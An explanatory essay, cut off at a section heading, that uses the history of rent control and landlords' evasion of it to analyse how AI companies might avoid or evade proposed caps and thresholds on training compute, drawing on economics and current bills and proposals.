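# Rent control and its evasion as a precedent for limits on AI training compute

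## What do rent control and compute caps limit?

Rent control is a legal limit on the rent that a landlord may charge for a home. Governments have used it for more than a century, and landlords have found many ways to avoid it, such as selling homes, moving them into exempt categories, redrawing flats on paper, or taking secret payments. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing work that a company may put into making artificial intelligence (AI) more capable. So far it seems to exist only in proposals. Both limits hold people below the level they would choose, which gives them a reason to look for a way round. The history of rent control may therefore give some warning of what AI developers would do under a cap.

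Nobody appears to have published a comparison of rent control and compute caps. Writers on AI governance who worry that a company might split one large training effort into several small ones usually compare this to banking instead. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and some customers split larger sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Lawyers call this structuring, and writers on AI governance have adopted the term.

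Banking rules on cash deposits resemble some limits on compute but not others. A depositor may pay in any amount of cash, and exceeding the threshold only triggers a report, whereas a landlord under rent control may not charge more than the limit. Compute rules include both kinds, which are easy to confuse because statutes and proposals express both as a number of operations.

Rent control is an imperfect precedent for compute caps because it limits price rather than quantity. A landlord may own any number of flats as long as the rent of each stays within the limit. A compute cap limits how much training a developer can do, whatever it pays for its chips.

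### How rent control works

The oldest form of rent control is the freeze. In 1915, after rent strikes in Glasgow, the British government froze rents on smaller homes at their August 1914 level. New York's controls date from 1943, when federal wartime price officials froze the city's rents at their 1 March level. Both governments meant these as emergency measures, but Parliament did not end rent regulation for most new private lettings until 1989, and the direct descendant of New York's wartime system still covers well over 10,000 apartments.

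A freeze is a simple rule, but it doesn't adjust for repair costs or inflation, so later systems let the rent rise by a permitted amount each year. In New York, a board appointed by the mayor votes annually on the increase for roughly a million "rent-stabilised" apartments, most of them in buildings with six or more apartments built before 1974. California has used a formula since 2020. Landlords in much of the state may raise a sitting tenant's rent each year by 5% plus inflation, up to a maximum of 10%.

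Most such laws also restrict eviction, since a landlord who could remove a tenant at will could start again at a higher rent. When a tenant leaves voluntarily, some places apply vacancy decontrol, which lets the rent return to the market level before the limit applies to the new tenancy. California has imposed this rule on its cities since the 1990s. In other places, the limit stays with the home when the tenant changes. If a tenant of twenty years pays half the market rent, her departure doubles the landlord's rent from that home only under vacancy decontrol.

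Every system leaves some homes out, usually for a respectable reason:

- **New buildings.** Legislators do not want to discourage construction. San Francisco's rent ordinance passes over buildings that opened after June 1979. California's statewide formula skips any building in its first fifteen years, so homes age into control.
- **Small buildings.** San Francisco at first left out buildings of up to four flats where the owner lived in one of them. Voters ended that exemption in 1994.
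- **Owner-occupied homes.** A flat whose owner lives in it has no rent to control, so a sale to someone who will move in takes the flat out of the system.
- **Short lets.** Germany's 2015 limit on rents in new contracts did not apply to lettings for temporary use.

Each exemption also gives landlords a way to take a home out of rent control. The unit that the law counts matters too, because rent control applies to a dwelling in a particular use, and an owner can change the use, or change what counts as one dwelling, without any construction.

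### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. It is measured in FLOP or in chip-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 (a one with fifteen zeros) FLOP a second, though real workloads often reach only about 40% of that. At 40%, 10,000 H100s take about a month to do 10^25 FLOP.

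A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers that engineers call parameters. Training is the process of fitting those numbers to data. Software feeds the model text in small pieces, or tokens, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and nudges the parameters so that it does slightly better. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

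Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The first figure is above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that recurs in both law and proposals, and the second is below it.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the arithmetic goes into producing the attempts.

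Inference means running a finished model to get outputs. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a company does it both for customers and for its own staff and software agents. The same chips can run inference one day and help train a new model the next. Reinforcement learning also includes a sort of inference, because the model generates attempts at tasks during training. Any limit on training therefore needs a rule about what counts as training, much as rent control needs a rule about what counts as a rented home.

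### Avoidance and evasion

Landlords can get around rent control lawfully, which is called avoidance, or unlawfully, which is called evasion. Selling a controlled flat to a family that will live in it is avoidance, since the sale is lawful in most cities. Keeping the tenant and taking an extra $300 a month in cash is evasion, and the landlord must hide the payment.

Suppose a law forbade training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A developer would avoid the limit if it stopped its run at 9 × 10^24 and used its spare chips to prepare better data, but would evade it if it continued to 3 × 10^25 and reported 9 × 10^24.

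Re-labelling and splitting can each be lawful avoidance or unlawful evasion, depending on how legislators word the rule. Re-labelling means reporting or reorganising a limited use of compute so that it counts as exempt. Splitting, or compute structuring, means dividing one training effort into parts that each stay under a limit. American law makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to keep the bank from reporting them, even when the customer obtained the money legally. Without that provision, breaking up the deposits would be ordinary avoidance.

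Avoidance and evasion also need different remedies. More inspectors will not stop avoidance, because it is not an offence, so the legislature has to rewrite the rule. Evasion can be common even under a well-drafted rule if nobody checks for it.

### Thresholds

The compute limits now in law are thresholds. A developer whose model crosses one takes on duties and may carry on.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks on its safeguards), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the Commission can add a model that used less compute.

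California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not limit the size of model a company may train. The federal government also had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

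A bill in Congress would restore a federal compute threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, again counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer's duties would increase with its size. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and a licensed outside organisation would also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

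The official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce, could raise this compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Under the same section, the official must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If it can only rise, more capable models will fall below it over time, even if their developers do nothing to evade it.

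The bill includes a power to stop a model, but compute alone would not trigger it. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the federal government could restrict a frontier model if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to an announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, was referred to two House committees that same day, the latest step listed in *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in LegiScan's database of legislation.

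### Ceilings

A compute ceiling limits how much compute any one training run may use. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. The paper describes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

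The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. These numbers are offered as examples, but they are very low. The ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold, and training the 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above would take six times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Companies could keep running their existing models.

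A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP and about five years to do 10^24. The hardware limit therefore does much to enforce the ceiling on training compute. A small unregistered cluster could reach the monitored range within weeks, but a developer would need many more chips, which are harder to hide, to pass the ban in any useful time.

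Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because models could otherwise keep improving under a fixed compute cap. Training runs in the monitored range could use only approved methods. The plan would exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars, much as every rent law has exempt categories. They insist that the limits apply worldwide, since a halt in one country would only let another take the lead. A city with rent control faces less of this risk, because landlords cannot move their buildings elsewhere.

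They judge the scheme "technically sufficient if implemented today" and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The American bill that comes closest to a compute cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The act has two parts that work differently. One is a permanent ban that depends on what a system can do, not on a count of operations. The sponsors' outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

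The temporary part of the bill does rely on a compute threshold. It would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Until then, 10^25 operations would in effect be a ceiling, whereas in Europe the same threshold triggers paperwork. After the pause, firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

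Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause and the ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the corporate death penalty for companies. A court that read "circumvent" broadly could treat splitting and re-labelling as offences even if the developer had obeyed the letter of the limit. American law already makes it a crime to split bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements.

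In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report from the day the bill was released, Cappelletti (2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

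### Share caps

A share cap limits the fraction of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable. Both detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, and date from the second half of 2026.

The first followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build ways to deliberately slow AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several ways to do so within the United States. One would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave about 5% for capability research, which includes training new models. These percentages, too, are examples.

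The plan states its limit as a pair of minimums because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research when much of the work is both. The plan would avoid the need for that distinction by requiring publication. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would pay for all the compute and share the results with every competitor. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise once the arrangement seemed to work.

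They still expect some leakage. In their projections, they assume that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective share would be closer to 10% than 5%. They also want companies to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either could turn inference for customers into a source of training data.

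Setting the customer minimum at 100% would turn the plan into a pause, and any chips without customers to serve would sit idle. The AI Futures Project lists that as an option too. It also suggests letting companies use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier, and limiting the risk that a company's work creates, as judged by outside assessors.

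Two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), wrote the November plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It starts with reporting, under a scheme called verified compute allocation disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and regularly publish the totals in chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality. An independent auditor would check the totals. The categories would include serving customers, monitoring for misuse, research that advances capabilities, other research, and idle time.

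Their hypothetical example of a disclosure has 64% of compute going to capability research and 19% to customers. From that starting point, the 15% cap they use to estimate their plan's effect would cut capability research by about three-quarters. They roughly calculate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. In that period, AI systems would do most AI research and progress would speed up sharply. They think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent disaster, and they would want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

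The 15% and 5% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two plans may classify the same research differently. Larsen and Dean count any work that advances capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Under the August plan, a good deal of this mixed work could count toward the 25% for safety if the company published it. The November plan acknowledges that it has no crisp definition and that many cases will be borderline.

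A ceiling limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, whereas a share cap sets no limit on the size of a single run. Under a 15% cap, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could devote 150,000 of them to capability research. In three months at 40% of top speed, those chips would do about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nearly five times California's threshold and more than 400 times MIRI's ceiling. If the company doubled its stock of chips, the permitted amount would also double.

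### A freeze on data centres

Sanders has also proposed a different kind of limit, which applies to buildings. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Companies could still use their existing centres for anything, including the largest training run that would fit. The closest thing in housing is a ban on new building, which restricts supply without limiting rents.

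The bill shows how much effort drafters put into defining the unit that a limit applies to. A site would count as an AI data centre if its operator used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also count if its power capacity exceeded 20 megawatts and it had the heavy electrical supply or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need. Adjacent and connected sites under common control would count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt test by dividing a site. Sites in different towns would count separately, although each might still fall under the "at scale" test.

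The moratorium would last until Congress had both expressly ended it and passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection for workers and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

### Law and proposal

The European and Californian thresholds are law. The FRONTIER Act and the two Sanders measures are bills, and the MIRI treaty and the AI Futures plans are proposals. No country appears to have a compute ceiling or a share cap in force. The closest existing restrictions are probably the American export controls on AI chips, which restrict who may obtain the chips but don't limit how much training a lawful owner may do.

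Evidence about actual compute caps is therefore thin, and experience with thresholds can fill only part of the gap. It can show how developers count operations and whether some trim a training run to stay below 10^25. But a company that crosses a threshold has to run tests, file reports and accept some publicity, which is a small burden for a firm with billions in revenue. Under a cap, it would have to give up the larger model altogether. Good behaviour under SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under a ban. Housing offers a far longer record of how people respond to an outright prohibition than AI regulation does so far.

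## Why does a ceiling invite evasion?

A rent ceiling lowers what a landlord may charge for a flat without lowering what people would pay to live in it. In a 1974 article, *A Theory of Price Control*, the economist Steven Cheung asked who gets the difference. The law takes it from the landlord without clearly giving it to anyone else. A sitting tenant benefits only while she stays, because she usually can't sell her place to the next tenant, and someone still looking for a flat has no claim to it. Cheung argued that people compete for such value through whatever terms the law doesn't regulate, and that this competition tends to use up some of it.

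Suppose a flat would let for $2,000 a month on the open market and the legal rent is $1,400. The tenant saves $600 a month, or $36,000 over five years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, those savings are worth about $31,800 on the day the tenant moves in. An applicant who expects to stay five years would come out ahead by paying the landlord anything less than that up front to get the flat. If he won't take cash, she can promise to do the repairs herself, buy his old sofa for $5,000, or go to more viewings than anybody else. The landlord can hold out for the quietest applicant or stop servicing the boiler.

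Under a rent ceiling, something other than price has to determine who gets a flat. Alston, Eggertsson and North (2012), in *Price controls, property rights, and institutional change*, mention assignment by the state, waiting, lotteries, fistfights and warfare. Most of these are wasteful. If forty people each lose a day's pay queuing for one flat, the landlord gains nothing from their loss. A secret payment of $20,000 wastes much less, because the landlord receives it and the tenant is still nearly $12,000 ahead. Cheung expected people to seek the least wasteful arrangement, given the law and how well officials enforced it. Landlord and tenant may therefore both prefer evasion to obedience.

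### The terms that stay free

Mulligan and Tsui (2016), in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, start from Cheung's premise that a ban on competing by price leaves other kinds of competition open. Many of their examples come from outside housing. During the Second World War, American regulators limited the price of candy bars, and manufacturers put less candy in each bar. The regulators had tied the ceiling to the weight printed on the package to prevent this, but the bars had weighed more than that, so manufacturers could shrink them without breaking the rule. Doctors in Japan, who faced a ceiling on the fee per visit, often told patients to come back and often split one injection into two so that it took two visits.

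In *The public domain*, Barzel (2012) uses the title phrase to mean value that nobody has secured as property. His main example is the American gasoline price controls of the 1970s. Motorists competed for cheap fuel by queuing. According to Mulligan and Tsui's account of his work, sellers lowered the octane, left out additives, shortened their opening hours and insisted on cash.

A landlord has plenty of room to adjust in this way. Mulligan and Tsui calculate that about half of American rental revenue in 2006 went on running costs such as repairs, management and services, rather than on paying for the building. The landlord in the example above, who lost 30% of his rent, could recover a good part of that loss by cutting these costs.

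Arnott (1995), in *Time for Revisionism on Rent Control?*, puts this in a formula that he traces to a 1975 article by Mark Frankena:

rent = price per unit of housing service × units of service

Housing service means everything the tenant gets from the flat, such as heat, working lifts and fresh paint. Rent is the amount of service multiplied by the price per unit, and rent control limits only the total. A flat that provides 100 units of service at $20 each rents for $2,000. At a legal rent of $1,400, the landlord can keep charging $20 a unit by cutting the service to 70 units. In Frankena's analysis, the price per unit rises in the short run because service has become scarcer, and renters are worse off. That result depends on landlords being able to cut service as fast as they like, but most buildings decay slowly, even when the owner spends nothing on them.

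A limit on training compute has a similar weakness. It caps the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but the developer wants a capable model and can still improve everything else that contributes to capability, including data and algorithms.

### The shadow price

Cheung's theory fits a compute cap less well than it fits rent control. The $600 in the housing example exists every month, whoever ends up with it. When a company obeys a compute cap, some research isn't done, so its value is never created and nobody can collect it.

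The company has a rough idea of what the missing research would be worth. In economics, a limit's shadow price is the value to a firm of one more permitted unit, minus what that unit would cost. It is zero if the limit doesn't bind.

In this example, which uses invented money figures, a company has 100 units of compute, each costing $2 million a year to own and run. The last unit serving customers brings in $2 million. Without a cap, the company would put 64 units into capability research, the share in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, because a 65th would be worth less than $2 million there. If the government caps research at 15%, the company can use only 15 units for it, and one more would be worth $5 million. The shadow price, which corresponds to the $600, is the $3 million the company would gain by secretly moving one unit from customers to research.

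If the value of research falls steadily from $5 million at the 15th unit to $2 million at the 64th, evading the cap completely would be worth $73.5 million a year (half of 49 × $3 million). The first hidden unit earns the company about $3 million and the 49th earns it almost nothing. A landlord's gains from evasion don't shrink like this, because the sixth $100 a month in cash is worth as much to him as the first. Small breaches of a compute cap therefore earn the most per unit, and they are probably also the hardest to notice.

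A landlord who evades a rent ceiling also needs a tenant to pay him, and that tenant may later complain to the rent board. A company can move a computing job from one category to another by itself, although some of its engineers would know.

### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

Anyone can estimate the rent gap from advertisements for uncontrolled flats nearby. The shadow price of compute is much harder for outsiders to estimate, unless companies can trade their allowances and so give them a market price. More generally, a regulator who fixes a quantity doesn't know what the limit will cost firms, whereas the uncertainty in fixing a price is about how much firms will do at that price.

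Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each kind of ignorance does more damage. His "price" is closer to a tax than to a rent ceiling. One of his examples is a pollution charge, where a firm pays for what it emits and decides for itself how much to emit. The equivalent for AI would be a tax on each chip-hour of capability research. If the regulator knew every cost and benefit beforehand, a tax and a cap could produce exactly the same result. Since it has to guess, either one will turn out somewhat wrong, and Weitzman derived an approximate formula for the difference:

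advantage of price over quantity ≈ σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

For compute, the regulated quantity would be restraint, meaning research that companies forgo. C″ is positive and measures how quickly the cost of each further unit of restraint rises. B″ is negative and measures how quickly the benefit of each further unit falls. σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The sign depends on B″ + C″, so a quantity limit is better when benefits curve more sharply than costs.

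Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would find the cheapest planes, but too few might come, which would be disastrous. Ordering a fixed number from each airline is inefficient but still preferable. The same reasoning applies for people who believe that AI becomes catastrophic past a particular level of capability, which may be why MIRI's treaty sets a ceiling instead of a tax. Someone who thinks the harm from AI grows gradually has more reason to favour a tax.

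Two other results in the paper favour quantity limits for AI. Prices work better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because a single price leads low-cost producers to make more and high-cost producers to make less. A large city has thousands of landlords with very different buildings, whereas the leading AI developers are few and use similar technology. Weitzman also found that quantities gain an advantage if restraint tends to cost most when it is most beneficial. A breakthrough in automated research could have that effect by making capability research both more profitable and more dangerous. Companies would then pay a tax and continue the research, but a cap would still limit them if they obeyed it.

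Weitzman's comparison depends on a large proviso, that the regulator can accurately monitor output or costs. Producers have a reason to mislead the regulator while it draws up the plan, but under this proviso they can't disguise the facts afterwards. Without it, the reward for evading a cap can change without the regulator knowing. With a tax of $1 per chip-hour, a company saves $1 for every hour it hides, and the regulator knows this because it set the tax. Under a cap, a hidden hour is worth the shadow price, which might be ten cents one year and $30 the next. The breakthrough that made restraint most valuable would also make evasion most profitable, and the regulator might not know about it.

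### The arithmetic of a share cap

Under a share cap, companies can also do more research by growing, because the limit rises with their total compute. The company above has 100 units of compute and may use 15 for capability research. If it wants to use 18, it can evade the cap by relabeling 3 units of research as something exempt. Or it can expand to 120 units, since 15% of 120 is 18. Of the 20 new units, 3 go to research and 17 to exempt uses.

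The appeal of the lawful route depends on what those 17 units earn. If customers will pay the full $2 million for each, the company loses nothing on them and has little reason to cheat. If each brings in only $1.5 million, the company loses $8.5 million on exempt work to gain a little under $9 million from the research. Re-labelling would give it almost the same gain from research without the loss. A slump in customer demand would therefore make evasion more tempting, even if the cap and the value of research stayed the same.

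Each exempt unit entitles the company to about 0.18 of a unit of research (15 divided by 85). At a shadow price of $3 million, this is worth about $530,000. The share cap works like a subsidy for exempt compute, and the company would accept a loss of up to roughly that amount on each exempt unit. It might, for instance, offer a generous free service. Customers would benefit, so this padding isn't pure waste, but it would also increase the amount of research the cap allows.

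Larsen and Dean's example includes idle chips in the total, and they count spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't yet started work as idle. If a regulator calculated the cap from that total, a company could pad it and get a larger allowance by buying chips and leaving them switched off. Larsen and Dean's plan to adjust chip-hours for quality would stop the company from using very old, cheap chips for this. Leaving idle time out of the total would prevent this kind of padding, but the company could then run pointless jobs on the spare chips instead.

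American regulators long limited the profit of electricity and telephone companies to a percentage of the capital they had invested. In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this kind of limit gives a company a reason to invest too much. If a utility may earn 8% on its capital and can raise money at 6%, every extra $100 million of plant adds $2 million a year to its profit, whether or not anyone needs the plant. Netz (1998), an overview of price regulation, discusses the Averch-Johnson model under the "unintended consequences" of limiting the rate of return. Some rent laws have a similar effect. Arnott describes how a generous rule might let a landlord raise the rent by $1.50 for every $1.00 of added cost, which would encourage him to spend more on maintenance.

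A fixed FLOP ceiling doesn't reward padding, because buying more chips for customers doesn't raise the limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run is the same for a company with a thousand chips as for one with a million. But the larger company can do more runs, so it has more to gain from splitting a large run into smaller ones.

### How the limits age

The gap between a frozen rent and the market rent is usually smallest on the day the freeze takes effect. If the market rent in the example rises by 4% a year and the legal rent stays at $1,400, the gap grows from $600 to about $1,560 a month after ten years. This happened on a large scale in Europe, where many governments kept their wartime freezes long after 1945 with only occasional adjustments. According to Arnott, controlled rents there fell to a fraction of those in newer, uncontrolled buildings.

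Indexing slows the growth of the gap between the legal rent and the market rent. If the legal rent rose 2% a year, the gap after ten years would be about $1,250. *A review of empirical evidence on the costs and benefits* (Turner and Malpezzi, 2003) notes that rent laws differ greatly in how closely permitted increases follow costs and market conditions. Two laws that impose the same rents in their first year can therefore create very different incentives for evasion later.

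A fixed FLOP ceiling also constrains companies more as they want larger training runs, but it limits capability less as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods would be a hundred times over the limit. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the low end of that range, a developer could train an equally capable model under the ceiling after a little over four years. At sixty-fold, the high end, the wait would be less than 14 months. These rates come from a period when developers could experiment with ever more compute, so progress might be slower under a cap.

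Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments would have to lower the ceiling over time if dangerous models became possible beneath it. He thinks that without research restrictions like those in MIRI's treaty, governments could probably hold back progress for only a few months. He warns that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem, which uses inference compute and so doesn't count towards a ceiling on training.

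Frozen rents and FLOP ceilings therefore have different effects as they age. Each year, a rent freeze saves the tenant more and gives the landlord a stronger reason to evade it. A FLOP ceiling may protect the public less each year, while companies want to break it as much as ever. Better algorithms could even raise the ceiling's shadow price, because each extra operation would add more capability.

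A share cap is more like an indexed rent. The permitted amount grows with the company, so the cap keeps cutting research by about the same proportion, provided the company's preferred split doesn't change. Larsen and Dean's cap would also cover experiments to improve algorithms and generating training data, so it would slow algorithmic progress directly, which a ceiling on single runs would not. The cap would still allow a lot of growth. If a company doubled its compute every year and its algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, 15% of its compute would accomplish six times as much as the year before.

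### Milder limits

In textbook models of a competitive market, any rent ceiling below the market rent does harm. Most economists have long accepted this. In a 1990 survey of members of the American Economic Association, 93.5% agreed, some with reservations, that rent ceilings reduce the quantity and quality of housing. Arnott argued that this view is based on old, strict controls such as New York's and Europe's wartime freezes. He argued that the softer laws of the 1970s and later, which allow annual increases and exempt new buildings, differ enough to be judged separately.

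Part of Arnott's case is theoretical. Flats differ, tenants have particular tastes, and searching takes time and money. When someone finds a flat that suits her unusually well, the landlord can charge more than he could in a perfectly competitive market. High rents then attract more landlords until none makes an unusual profit, and some flats stand empty. In a model of this kind that he developed with Masahiro Igarashi, a moderate ceiling helps by limiting landlords' power over tenants, while a strict one does harm.

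In other models in his survey, a landlord can't recognise a bad tenant until she has lived in the flat for a while. He then raises her rent to get rid of her, and she moves to a landlord who doesn't know her. Each landlord ignores the cost to the next one, and the tenant keeps paying to move. Limiting rent increases during a tenancy and banning eviction stop this, and can leave even good tenants better off.

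The evidence for such benefits is thin. Arnott considered the effects of soft controls in North America almost imperceptible outside New York and perhaps Toronto. He compared detecting them to hearing a whispered conversation across a noisy street, so a failure to find harm doesn't prove that there was none. He also didn't claim that legislators would choose the beneficial version. Turner and Malpezzi found surprisingly few direct tests of whether housing markets are competitive and wrote that the newer models had "yet to be thoroughly tested". In *Rent control*, Hubert also calls the evidence fragmented and concludes that much depends on the details of each law.

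Most economists don't seem to have changed their minds about the best-known cases. *A visual essay in housing economics* reports that in 2012 only 2% of a panel of prominent economists agreed that rent control had improved affordable housing in New York and San Francisco. Arnott had already argued for giving New York's experience little weight, writing that judging soft controls by it might be like inferring the effects of a gentle breeze from those of a hurricane.

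His argument suggests that a mild compute cap could cause much less trouble than the history of rent freezes would imply. Without a cap, the example company would put 64 units into research. With a cap of 60, the shadow price would be about $240,000, compared with $3 million under the 15% cap, and the company would gain about $500,000 a year by evading the cap completely, compared with $73.5 million. The cut in research is about a twelfth as large, but the gain from evasion is only about 1/150 as large because it grows with the square of the cut.

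Arnott's reasons for thinking that mild rent control might do some good are harder to apply to AI. AI developers don't have tenants, and a compute cap isn't meant to lower anyone's prices. The closest parallel is probably with the landlords who pass bad tenants along. If each company speeds up its research partly because its rivals do, and ignores the pressure this puts on them, then a modest cap on all of them might hurt them very little, though each would still gain by being the only one to break it.

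The compute caps now under discussion, however, are strict. By Arnott's distinction, Larsen and Dean's 15% cap and MIRI's ceiling belong with the wartime rent freezes, whose harmful effects he did not dispute. A government could begin with a looser cap and tighten it gradually, which would keep the incentive to cheat low while auditors gained experience, but such a cap would restrict very little research in its first years.

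## Does a cap shrink supply?

Economists object to strict rent control mainly because they expect it to leave fewer homes for rent. The best-known test comes from San Francisco, where voters in November 1994 narrowly voted to bring one group of old buildings under rent control and leave out very similar newer ones.

*The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) treated the vote as a natural experiment. The vote ended the exemption for small buildings, which held about 44% of the city's rental homes in 1990. But the city's law had never applied to anything built after mid-1979, so a three-flat building from 1975 came under control and one from 1982 did not. The study compared buildings of two to four flats dating from 1900–1979 with similar ones from 1980–1990, within each zip code and year, so that a boom in one neighbourhood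 would affect both groups. It used address records to follow about 46,000 tenants until 2016, wherever in the country they moved.

Rent control helped tenants who already had a flat. In 2000–2004, about 18% of the tenants without rent control still lived at their 1993 address. Rent control raised that share by 3.5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. It raised the share still living anywhere in San Francisco by 4.5 points, from 51%, which suggests that most of the people it kept in their flats would otherwise have left the city. The effect looked larger for Black and Hispanic tenants than for white ones, although the Black sample was small and the authors had to infer race from names and addresses.

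In the neighbourhoods where prices rose fastest, however, tenants over 40 who had moved in less than four years before were about 11 percentage points less likely to keep their flat if it was rent-controlled. The authors suspect that landlords tried hardest to remove tenants where they had the most to gain.

The supply of rental homes in San Francisco fell. By the late 2000s, rent control had cut the number of renters in the affected buildings by about 15% of the early-1990s level. The number living in flats still under control fell further, by 25%, because some owners had rebuilt and rented out the new, exempt flats. The number of owner-occupiers rose by 8%. The total number of residents fell by about 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in this sample, so the city may have lost very little housing overall.

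The widely cited 15% figure is also imprecise. Its standard error is 7.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 29%. The evidence that owners changed the use of their buildings is much stronger. Rent control made a building about 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership, with a standard error of 0.6 points.

The famous 5.1% rise in citywide rents comes from a 2018 working paper by Diamond and colleagues, who estimated it with an economic model rather than observing it directly. In the 2019 version, they say only that the lost supply "likely" drove up rents. The size is plausible, because losing 15% of the homes in a group that makes up 44% of the rental stock would remove up to 6.6% of the total. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they put the cost to tenants at $2.9 billion, 42% of it borne by people who had not yet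 moved to San Francisco. They thought the residents of 1994 benefited overall.

48 Hills' *The flaws in Stanford's anti-rent-control study*, an opinion piece on a local news site, blames the lost homes on loopholes that let owners evict tenants, not on rent control. The study can't settle this because the same legal loopholes were available for every building in it, so it measured the effect of rent control only with those loopholes in place.

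### The wider evidence

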